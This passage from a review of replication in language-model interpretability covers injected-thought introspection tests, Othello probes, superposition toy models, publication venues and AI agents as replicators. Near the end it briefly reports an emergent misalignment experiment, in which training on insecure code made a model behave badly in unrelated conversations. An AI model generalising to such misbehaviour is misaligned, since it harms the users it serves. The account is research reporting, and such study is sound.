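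The evidence on rhyming is less direct. To find a rhyme for "bent", open models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features specific to the rhyme. But a model could do this without planning ahead, by using these features only once it reaches the rhyming word. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter test from work by Hanna and Ameisen, in which the model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must affect what the model writes.

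Addition is the most troubling case. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, much as small networks trained on modular addition do. Attribution graphs instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table, each covering particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not shape. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without revealing a general rule.

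Goodfire noticed that some of the narrow features it found in an open model resemble the ones Anthropic found for addition in Claude. This may be only weak evidence that Anthropic's finding transfers, because both teams used the same kind of transcoder, which may break a smooth mechanism into narrow pieces in any model. Applying a different method to the open model would help show whether the narrow features come from the model or from the transcoder.

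Most tests use small models, partly because larger ones are expensive to test. A CLT for a 12-layer model needs 78 sets of output weights because every feature can write to every later layer. It would need 12 if each feature wrote to only one layer. At the size Goodfire chose, the CLT has about 2.9 billion output weights, while the model it explains has 124 million parameters. Behaviours that appear only in larger models are therefore the hardest to check.

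### Do open models notice injected thoughts?

A later Anthropic result has received much closer outside scrutiny. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude can report on its own internal state. To make a vector for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey subtracted the model's activations on a neutral prompt from those on a prompt about the concept. He then added the vector to the residual stream while asking Claude whether it noticed an injected thought:

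$$h' = h + \alpha(a_{\text{concept}} - a_{\text{baseline}}).$$

With the best layer and strength $\alpha$, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They could do this before writing anything that might have revealed the concept to them. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and that its mechanism could be shallow.

The largest independent test is Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They ran nearly 88,000 injection trials on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts across many layers and strengths, and excluded incoherent answers.

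| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection (best layer) | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept (best layer) | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The open models did somewhat worse than Claude on the share of correct names, which is the figure to compare with Claude's 20%. Zero false alarms out of 30 is encouraging, but the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

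The guesses of "apple" suggest the models notice something odd without knowing what it is. Other results support this. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but at many layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also appeared later in the answer than wrong ones. The continuing injection may simply push the model towards the word, so naming it may not involve introspection.

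Detection has problems too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a setting where it distinguished the two, it said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think there is some introspection, because at that setting Qwen reported an injection in itself more often than it gave either of these other answers.

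Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) challenged the result more directly in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In the original experiment, the model's state was unusual in every injection trial, so the model could pass just by sensing that something was odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the original pattern, but they also described many of the "obsessed" trials as injections. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. When Singh and colleagues let the first two models choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen3-32B mostly chose neither.

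The test can't rule out introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could monitor its thoughts without being able to identify their source, and a prompt about an obsession does change the model's internal state. But their result shows that a model can pass the original test without being able to distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found a simpler failure in a smaller model. Injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater, and this shift explained all of its apparent detection. The model could still identify which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, which a bias towards "yes" can't explain. But it could do this only when the injection came in the earliest layers, where changing the activations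 is close to changing the words.

Results also depend on the training a model receives after its initial training on text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The finished version had no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at one strength. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. This fits Lindsey's finding that some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse, although Lindsey also co-wrote the Gemma study. A model that reports nothing may therefore have learned to deny having thoughts.

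### What another model can say about the original

By Nosek and Errington's standard, the introspection studies on open models test a claim about language models in general, not the one about Claude Opus 4.1. Qwen2.5-72B's failure therefore counts against only the general claim. Successes in other open models make it less likely that a bug in Anthropic's private code explains the original result, but they can't confirm the 20% figure or show that Claude uses the same mechanism.

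A flaw found in a test on one model is more likely to apply to other models than a finding about the model itself. If Llama can pass an introspection test by detecting that something is odd, then passing is weaker evidence of introspection in Claude too, even though nobody has shown that Claude passes for the same reason. Similarly, if cross-layer transcoders represent a helix as a lookup table in an open model, Anthropic's account of addition in Claude needs support from another method. A failure to reproduce a result on another model is therefore most informative when it identifies why the method could mislead.

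The "obsessed" trials in Singh and colleagues' control change only the prompt, so anyone with ordinary access to the same version of Claude could run them without its weights. If Claude often reported an injected thought in these trials, the original result would look much more like general anomaly detection. That explanation would be less likely for Claude if it rarely did so, regardless of the results on Llama.

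## What must be released before outsiders can replicate a result?

What a team releases determines which of its claims outsiders can check, and how closely. For example, people outside Anthropic can send Claude new prompts but can't ablate its attention heads.

### What each material allows

Model weights matter most, because researchers need the original network to rerun an experiment on it or re-test a claim about it. Without the weights, they have to train an equivalent network or use a different one. In the modular addition dispute, Zhong and colleagues had released a network that had supposedly learned the Clock, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could look for the Clock inside it.

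Outsiders need training checkpoints to study when a mechanism formed, because the finished weights don't show it. The studies of how induction heads and the IOI circuit develop used checkpoints from Pythia. According to *Pythia* (2023), this was the first model family to combine a consistent design across sizes with a single data order and checkpoints that researchers can link to the exact text seen so far. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 144 intermediate checkpoints according to *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024). Researchers can use the link to the text to study whether a mechanism depends on a model's training data, as Aoyama and colleagues argue for induction heads.

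Comparing models that differ only in random seed shows whether training regularly produces a mechanism or one run produced it by chance. A Stanford group released five such models with GPT-2 small's architecture, which made the seed comparison on IOI possible.

Public training data lets others build an equivalent model. Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer transformers on the Pile, a public text collection, instead of Anthropic's internal data to make the experiments more reproducible. They suspected that some features are peculiar to the dataset, so someone who replicates the work with different text may miss those features even if they make no mistakes.

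Anthropic also published a browser for the features of 90 dictionaries. Readers can use it to check whether a label fits the examples shown, but not to run new text or ablate a feature. Anthropic doesn't appear to have released the transformers or the dictionaries, and both Nanda and shehper trained new dictionaries on other models. Retraining is a poor substitute when the dispute is about one feature, because a dictionary trained from another seed may not contain it.

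With the experiment code, outsiders can rerun the experiment and resolve ambiguities in the paper, such as whether the autoencoder loss is a sum or an average. But they may be tempted to rerun the code instead of writing their own, and a rerun would not have exposed the flaw in Conjecture's sparsity penalty. It is probably safest to write the experiment from the description first and then compare it with the released code.

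Prompts and raw scores are the easiest things to release, and they can be enough to challenge a result. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that probes could predict the locations of places from Llama-2's activations. (A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations.) *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tried to predict the same locations from the spelling of the names alone, which requires no access to Llama-2. The table shows the share of variance explained.

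| Places | Spelling alone | Probe, 7-billion model | Probe, 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 61% | 88% | 91% |
| United States | 46% | 80% | 86% |
| New York City | 33% | 22% | 36% |

The New York probes therefore provide little evidence that Llama-2 has a map of the city, while the world and US results hold up much better. Garg could make this comparison because the original team had released the names, locations and train-test split. Garg also repeated one of the New York probes and got 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

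### What outsiders had for each headline result

| Result | Published | Available to outsiders | Main outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 2022 | Scoring method; other developers' open models | Transfer tests |
| IOI circuit | 2022 | GPT-2 small, public since 2019; code | Re-tests |
| Board state in an Othello model | October 2022 | Weights, games and code | Re-tests, transfer tests |
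| Fourier method for modular addition | January 2023 | Recipe for a network that is cheap to train | Reimplementations, transfer tests |
| Features in a one-layer model | October 2023 | Public training text, detailed training advice, feature browser | Reimplementations |
| Features in Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | Description of the method | Transfer tests |
| Features in GPT-4 | 2024 | Code and dictionaries for GPT-2 small only | Tests of the method on GPT-2 small |
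| Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku | March 2025 | Description of the method; open versions by August 2025 | Transfer tests |

Researchers have re-tested the IOI circuit so many times partly because Wang and colleagues studied a model that was already public. Critics could keep the model and the circuit fixed and change only the ablation. Weights usually matter most for replication, but the Fourier method is an exception because the claim was about networks trained on modular addition in general.

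### The Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips any line of opposing discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares such as "A4", never the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check for memorisation, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it. That model's error rate was only 0.02%.

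Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27–29% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The team concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly. They also adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board.

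This was a problem for interpretability more broadly, because methods such as sparse autoencoders assume that models represent features as directions, which a linear probe should be able to read. However, a non-linear probe might itself be calculating the board from simpler information in the activations.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023), Nanda re-tested the released model. Some of its neurons were active on every other move, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. On odd moves, one neuron seemed to detect white on D1 and black on E2, and on even moves the opposite colours. This makes sense because the model predicts moves for both players, and the next move depends on whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not on whether it is black.

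A calculation shows why a linear probe fails when discs are coded by colour. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. If the model represents only $m$ and $t$, a linear probe for black discs calculates $am + bt + c$ for some weights $a$, $b$ and $c$.

| Disc | Player to move | $m$ | $t$ | Probe's score |
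|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | $a + b + c$ |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | $-a - b + c$ |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | $-a + b + c$ |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | $a - b + c$ |

The average score is $c$ for both black and white discs, whatever the weights. The colour is the product $mt$, which a weighted sum can't compute but a hidden layer can. A linear colour probe still gets many squares right, since it can recognise empty squares and use other clues.

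Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically on the same weights. The best linear probe was 75.0% accurate when it classified squares by colour, but 99.6% accurate when it classified them as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The best non-linear probe for colour was 98.7% accurate.

They also checked that the model uses these directions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. Over 1,000 test cases, the model's predicted legal moves then averaged 0.10 errors against the legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues' more complicated method averaged 0.12, and leaving the activations unchanged averaged 2.72.

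So the main claim, that the model tracks the board and uses it to choose moves, is now better supported, but the claim that the representation is non-linear did not hold up. The board representation also doesn't fully explain how the model chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty.

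The 2023 paper isn't strictly independent, because Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both it and the original. But Nanda wrote his earlier write-up as an outsider, and Wattenberg had expected the representation to be non-linear, which makes his support for the correction more credible. Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours and said the project would have been impossible without the released weights, games and code. Finding a linear representation of the board in a newly trained Othello model wouldn't have shown that the original model had one too.

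More than three years later, Garg tested the same checkpoint on 1,000 new games and got 74.5% accuracy with the linear colour probe and 98.6% with the "mine" and "theirs" probe. Garg also added a comparison missing from the earlier work, a simple method that remembers who placed a disc on each square and ignores all flips. This method is about 80% accurate. The linear colour probe does worse, so its 75% accuracy was not evidence that the model calculates flips. The "mine" and "theirs" probe closes 92% of the gap between the simple method and perfect accuracy.

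The released games also made transfer tests possible. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, used them to train seven other language models, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The models' internal representations were also very similar once aligned by a linear map, although two models could be this similar without tracking who owns each disc. Probes test for ownership tracking more directly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear "mine" and "yours" probe works even in a one-layer model, and *MetaOthello* (2026) found the same kind of board representation in models trained on variants of the game.

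### Shared tools and dictionaries

Much of this work relies on free software. Nanda left Anthropic, where researchers had an internal tool called Garcon, and found little public software for studying a model's internals, so he created TransformerLens in 2022. The original modular addition study, the ACDC circuit search and the Othello re-test all used it, as did Connor Kissane's partial replication of the sudden formation of induction heads. Students can replicate the IOI analysis by following its tutorials. Version 3.0, announced in April 2026, supports about 9,000 models (TransformerLens, 2026).

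*SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) is a library for training new sparse autoencoders and loading existing ones. Neuronpedia's developers announced their feature browser in March 2024.

Very large models are difficult to study even when their weights are public. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory just to run. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for researchers to experiment on such models without hosting them. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight library, which turns it into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF inserts the operations into a run of the model and returns the requested values. Other people can store that list and run it again, which avoids many of the differences in set-up that make reruns fail.

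Three collections of trained dictionaries save outsiders the most work. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers every layer of two of Google's open models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) does the same for one of Meta's, partly so that other teams don't have to train the same dictionaries again. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) extends the approach to a newer model family.

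| Collection | Released | Models covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Over 400 autoencoders, over 30 million features |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 autoencoders with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | All Gemma 3 sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Autoencoders and transcoders with over 1 trillion parameters in total |

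Gemma Scope 2 covers both the base and chat versions of each model. It also includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest sizes, so outsiders can try circuit tracing on them without first training a transcoder.

### What sharing doesn't solve

Studies that use the same software can share its errors. Before version 3, TransformerLens converted every supported model into a single common implementation, so one error there could affect many studies. Version 3 also stopped adjusting a model's weights by default, so the same experiment can produce different internal values in older and newer versions even without a bug. A replicator should report the version used and, for an important result, repeat the key measurement in separate software.

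Most of the research also uses convenient models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, even though much more capable open models were already available. Repeated success on GPT-2 small and Pythia may therefore be weak evidence about the models people actually use.

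Shared dictionaries similarly limit what a replication can show. Two teams that use Gemma Scope may agree about a feature only because they share a dictionary, and another training run might not find that feature again. Checking this means training another dictionary, and the computing power and storage required become a serious obstacle for larger models. Nanda's one-layer replication needed only one graphics card, but Gemma Scope used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of storage. Gemma Scope 2 needed about 110 petabytes of storage. Bricken and colleagues warned in 2023 that a dictionary for a large model could cost more to train than the model itself.

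Outsiders therefore depend on a few companies to keep producing these collections, and those companies may stop. Google DeepMind's team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it hopes the release will still be useful.

None of these resources gives outsiders access to the internals of Claude or GPT-4. A company could use a remote service like NDIF to run outsiders' ablations on its own servers without handing over the model. The company would have to block requests that copy out the weights and perhaps limit how many activations each user can collect. Even with those limits, outsiders could re-test a claim on the original model.

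## Where are replications published, and who gets credit?

Checking another team's work takes days or weeks even with all the right materials, and machine learning mostly rewards new results. Replications of interpretability findings have appeared beneath the original papers, in forum posts and tweets, at workshops, and in a journal. These outlets differ in how much credit they give and how likely readers are to hear about a failed replication.

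### Comments beneath the original paper

Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own website and posts comments from outside researchers below some papers. The idea came from Distill, an online journal that had experimented with publishing discussions of an article. The induction-head replications by Scherlis and Lieberum appeared as comments of this kind, and a larger set of replications accompanies *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

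The paper studies small networks that squeeze a list of features $x$ into a shorter list of numbers $h$ and then try to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The network keeps only the most important features when features are active most of the time, but stores extra ones in superposition when they are rarely active. The paper's phase diagrams show which solution is best for each combination of rarity and importance.

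| Replicator | Affiliation at the time | What they reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan | Redwood Research | Basic results, phase diagrams, one plot of how features are arranged |
| Tom McGrath | DeepMind | Basic results, phase diagrams |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing | OpenAI | Basic results, how features share dimensions, sudden jumps in training |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn | Future of Humanity Institute | Key graphs of the basic results, and similar patterns in very small models |
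| Marius Hobbhahn | University of Tübingen | Basic results, the whole section on when features line up with neurons |

Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer also replicated several results before looking for ways to train toy models without superposition, but Schiefer was an author of the original paper.

According to Elhage and colleagues, the outside replicators reimplemented the experiments in their own code, working from an early draft. The experiments were among the easiest in interpretability to repeat, and Wu and Mossing reported "very little fuss" in doing so.

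Some replicators went further than the original. Sachan found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, and Redwood later developed this finding into a separate paper. McGrath solved the smallest case exactly.

### The solution that the authors had missed

McGrath's network compresses two features into one number, $h = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and rebuilds each feature as $\text{ReLU}(w_i h)$, with the offsets $b$ left out. The original team had calculated exact losses only for particular weights. McGrath found a formula for the expected loss at any weights, using the fact that a ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative, so the integral only has to cover the region where the input is positive.

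The formula revealed a kind of solution that McGrath called the "confused feature" regime, which the paper had not included for unrelated features. If the features are 0.8 and 0.6, opposite weights of 1 and −1 give an $h$ of 0.2, and the network rebuilds the features as 0.2 and 0. With equal weights of $1/\sqrt2$, it rebuilds both as 0.7, which is much closer. But if only the first feature is active, at 0.8, opposite weights rebuild it perfectly, while equal weights give 0.4 for both.

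The best choice therefore depends on how often the features are active. The table gives the average squared error when both features matter equally and active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Chance that each feature is active | Keep one feature | Opposite weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.031 |

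Among these three choices, equal weights are best when each feature is active more than about 57% of the time. This corrects the map for common features but doesn't affect the paper's main claim, which is about rare ones. McGrath also found settings with two separate low points in the loss. If larger networks have them too, training could move from one to another, which might explain the sudden jumps.

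Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised equal weights could be a solution unless the features were correlated. They told Wu and Mossing that the replication made them more confident that their surprising results didn't come from a quirk or a bug.

### What invitation buys, and what it costs

Replicators who are invited early can finish their checks in time to improve the paper. Elhage and colleagues, for example, credit Sachan and McGrath with clarifying the paper's explanation of the phase diagrams. The replicators also get more recognition than most, because their named comments appear where every reader of the paper can find them, often with a public reply.

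The main problem is selection, because the authors invited people with whom they had already discussed preliminary results. Every replication printed below the paper succeeded, but readers can't tell whether anyone else tried and failed without reporting it. This hardly matters for toy models, which a sceptic can retrain with little compute. It would matter much more for a result on Claude, where outsiders would have to rely on whoever got access. Authors could reduce the problem by naming all invitees before the work starts, so that readers could at least see if a comment was missing.

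The comments can also include work done after publication, such as Nanda's re-test of the Othello model. The re-test is more persuasive because Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-models paper, had already argued that the model might represent the board linearly using different features, when the published evidence pointed the other way. Nanda reached the same idea independently and then tested it. The prediction could have failed, although it's unclear whether a failure would also have been published in the comments.

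### Forums and social media

Anyone can post a replication on a forum within days. Cunningham and Smith's reimplementation of Conjecture's autoencoders and Nanda's first write-up on Othello both appeared on forums. Forum readers can also find errors quickly, as they did with the ghost gradients in Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries.

The drawback is that useful results are hard to find. Lan and colleagues cite a comment on a forum post by the IOI authors. The commenter re-tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces internal values with values from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original logit differences. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and a newcomer reading about the circuit's 87% score would be unlikely to find them.

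The argument over autoencoders trained on random transformers took place partly on X, where Samuel Marks wrote that the experiment had been done at least three times. If so, scattered publication may be wasting researchers' time as well as making evidence harder to find.

### Workshops and conferences

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, has published some of the best corrections to earlier findings. The paper on Othello's linear board representation appeared there in 2023, and the study that reinterpreted the negative name movers as copy-suppression heads followed in 2024. Both papers reported a new positive finding, which a plain replication lacks.

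For 2026, BlackboxNLP added a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results. In the call for papers, the organizers ask for random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other models and data, and admit that such work is "typically challenging to publish". The related Reproducibility Challenge welcomes negative results. The organizers say these studies often lack a venue because their scope is narrow, and that the aim is to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity. This may reassure the original authors, but researchers replicating a result need to be able to question whether it is valid.

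Larger conferences also officially accept such work. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* for 2026 lists negative findings and papers that "reproduce (or fail to reproduce) previous results". The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP invites demonstrations of faults in widely used data pipelines and evaluation metrics. Replications are therefore eligible, but these calls don't show whether reviewers rate them as highly as new methods.

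### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

The most established route is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau started in 2018. Its organisers aimed it largely at students doing coursework, according to MLRC's announcement for 2023. It first published through the journal ReScience and moved in 2023 to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open reviews. In 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

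According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement, careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal TMLR, and those selected can then present it at NeurIPS. The study counts as a journal paper but not as a NeurIPS proceedings paper.

The new NeurIPS track is less useful for the findings discussed here because its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits submissions to studies of work published at top conferences or journals since 2025. That rules out the original papers on induction heads, the IOI circuit, modular addition and one-layer dictionaries. *Circuit Tracing* is recent enough, but Anthropic published it on its own site. MLRC's *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025* call had accepted studies of any paper from a top venue, regardless of date. TMLR can still publish replications of older work, and BlackboxNLP's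 special track has no stated date limit.

### Two reproductions of one paper

TMLR has published two studies of the same interpretability result, so readers can compare what each found. The original result comes from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which examines what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. For example, given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple".

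GPT-2 small usually copied the false word. Ortu and colleagues traced the competition between the false word and the factual answer to a few attention heads. When they multiplied the attention that two of these heads, 10.7 and 11.10, paid to the false word by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to about 50%. The IOI paper had called the same two heads negative name movers.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. Attention mattered more than the MLPs, and the helpful heads lowered the false answer's score rather than raising the true one's. One claim failed for Pythia. Neither the new nor the original results supported the idea that factual information sits at the subject's position.

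Dotsinski and colleagues also found a mistake in the data. The original paper said that it used only prompts for which the model gave the true answer when nothing contradicted that answer, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and 9,137 of the 10,000 for Pythia met this condition. They filtered the prompts again before running their tests.

Rewording the prompt mattered as much as changing the heads. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small was as likely to give the true answer as the false one. The table shows shares of all prompts.

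| Prompt and heads | True answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence, normal heads | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Repeated sentence, strengthened heads | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Question, normal heads | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Question, strengthened heads | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The paper gives 94% for the last combination, but this excludes prompts where the model gave neither answer. The effect largely disappeared in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the two most helpful heads, or switching off the most harmful one, raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

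Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reran the original experiments and got mostly matching results. Their most informative test replaced the false statement in the prompt with a true one, such as that Apple developed the iPhone. Strengthening the heads should do no harm here if they suppress falsehoods, but should cause errors if they suppress copying in general. With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 small gave the right answer less than 70% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that head 10.7 suppresses copying on all kinds of text, and it makes the original label, "factual recall heads", misleading.

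Both teams noticed that many prompts contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Campregher and colleagues found the answer inside the subject in 62% of GPT-2's prompts. With the heads at ten times their usual strength, the model was right on 71% of those prompts and on 23% of the rest. Much of the apparent recall was probably copying from a different part of the sentence.

Campregher and colleagues used the original data and repeated the incorrect description of how it had been filtered. They also used that description to explain why GPT-2's prompts give away the answer more often than Pythia's. Their rerun could match the published numbers without exposing the mistake, which was found only because another team checked each prompt.

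The two studies are independent of the original team but not fully independent of each other. Both came from the University of Amsterdam, where a course builds its curriculum around the challenge, and Maria Heuss co-wrote both. They show that students can make substantial corrections when a course gives them time and a journal will publish the result.

### Why so few people do it

The MLRC organisers at NeurIPS acknowledge that reproductions are not easily rewarded in a field that usually judges work by its novelty. Joseph Miller, who led the study of how ablation choices change circuit scores, discussed the problem in a 2025 online thread about the shortage of AI safety replications. Miller said that rerunning released code is usually straightforward. Rewriting an experiment exactly is rarer and much more likely to expose bugs and poor design choices, but it takes a long time and often brings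 little reward. Miller did it mostly because the work also produced a software library.

People seem to replicate results most often when they need them for something else, as with many of the replications covered so far. Redwood was preparing its own paper on toy models, Cunningham and Smith went on to a new study, and the Amsterdam students had a course to complete. This pattern would favour experiments that need few resources and methods that others want to build on. A result that takes many resources to replicate and has few practical uses would go unchecked.

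Some replications never become papers. One researcher repeated an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researcher removed every training example containing a command that gives all users full access to a file, and the bad behaviour still appeared. This ruled out one simple explanation, but the researcher reported it only in a comment on Twitter. Someone else spent three hours replicating parts of a paper on subliminal learning the day it came out, and also shared the results only on Twitter.

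Nobody appears to have counted the failed attempts to replicate interpretability results. Miller has the impression that many AI safety papers contain important bugs that nobody notices, but that is one person's experience. Another forum user proposed an organisation to replicate safety research, arguing that failures were common, but a reader objected that the post gave no examples.

Without a count of all attempts, the published success rate could be badly misleading. Suppose 20 teams try to replicate a finding and half succeed. If all ten successes are published but only two of the failures are, readers see a success rate of 83%. Nosek and Errington could report a success rate for the social and behavioural sciences because the projects they reviewed had kept track of every attempt, but interpretability has no comparable record.

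### A platform for small results

Lan and colleagues propose a website for results too small for a paper, including failed replications, single extra ablations and half-finished experiments. Other researchers could comment on them or continue the work. Each contributor would build a public portfolio, much as programmers do on GitHub, and could choose to stay anonymous. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge and revise.

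The most original part tracks which claims depend on which. Users would link a claim to the specific plots, experiments and assumptions behind it, not just to whole papers. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the site would lower its estimate of the claim and alert people following it. Had this been in place when Dotsinski and colleagues reported the filtering mistake in the *Competition of Mechanisms* data, anyone reading an explanation that relied on the filter would have seen a warning.

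The numerical estimates are harder to defend. If a claim needs three independent assumptions, each 90% likely, the chance that all three hold is about 73%. But assumptions in interpretability often rest on the same code or data, so they can fail together, and the 90% is itself a judgement. Lan and colleagues accept that such scores are only suggestions and that different researchers would map the same argument differently. The links are useful even without the scores, but building them would take a lot of work. Lan and colleagues want AI agents to do much of it, with people checking the output.

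They also answer several objections to common guidelines:

- **Practical success is enough.** If an intervention steers a model well, one might not care whether the explanation is right. They reply that someone still has to define "well" and check that the test represents real use.
- **Standards would restrict research.** They want minimal guidelines that researchers can revise, and they don't want passing a checklist to count as proof of quality.
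- **Good practice is too hard to define.** They would require researchers to report uncertainty where no exact threshold makes sense.
- **The field is too young or changes too fast.** They reply that early drafts would expose disagreements, and that general methods such as activation patching are likely to last.

The worry about restriction deserves more weight than they give it. In their invented example of a medical audit, the auditor rejects a study because it measured probability instead of the logit difference. That might be right in this case, but the IOI re-tests showed that different measures and ablations can answer different questions. A guideline requiring a single measure or ablation could make results agree without improving the explanation. Asking authors to report several measures and justify their main one would be safer.

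The platform's biggest problem is that it has no users yet, as Lan and colleagues admit. A portfolio of replications will attract researchers only if employers, supervisors or funders value it, and a new website can't make them do so. Paying people to do replications is a more direct solution. Second Look Research, a group that publishes open-source replications of AI safety and interpretability work, has run a summer fellowship for this. Many of its most interesting results so far have come from repeating old experiments on newer models. Funders could go further and pay for a list of replications chosen in advance, with a public report required on each whatever the outcome, which would give interpretability its first real count of failed replications.

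## Can AI agents carry out the replications?

An AI agent is a language model that can plan a task, write and run code, and use the results to decide what to do next. Human researchers rarely get credit for replications, but agents can do them without that incentive. Interpretability should suit agents better than most fields because its best-known results concern small public models, so experiments are short and cost little to run. The methods are also fairly standard, and Barez and colleagues describe how researchers can package probing, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery as tools an agent can call. Researchers can also compare an agent's findings with published circuits, though a model whose training data included those circuits may simply repeat them.

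### Checking a project by running it

*The Story is Not the Science* presented MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator, in February 2026. The evaluator runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and receives a project's plan, code, data and final report, along with a walkthrough of the code. When humans did the research, the plan and report come from their paper.

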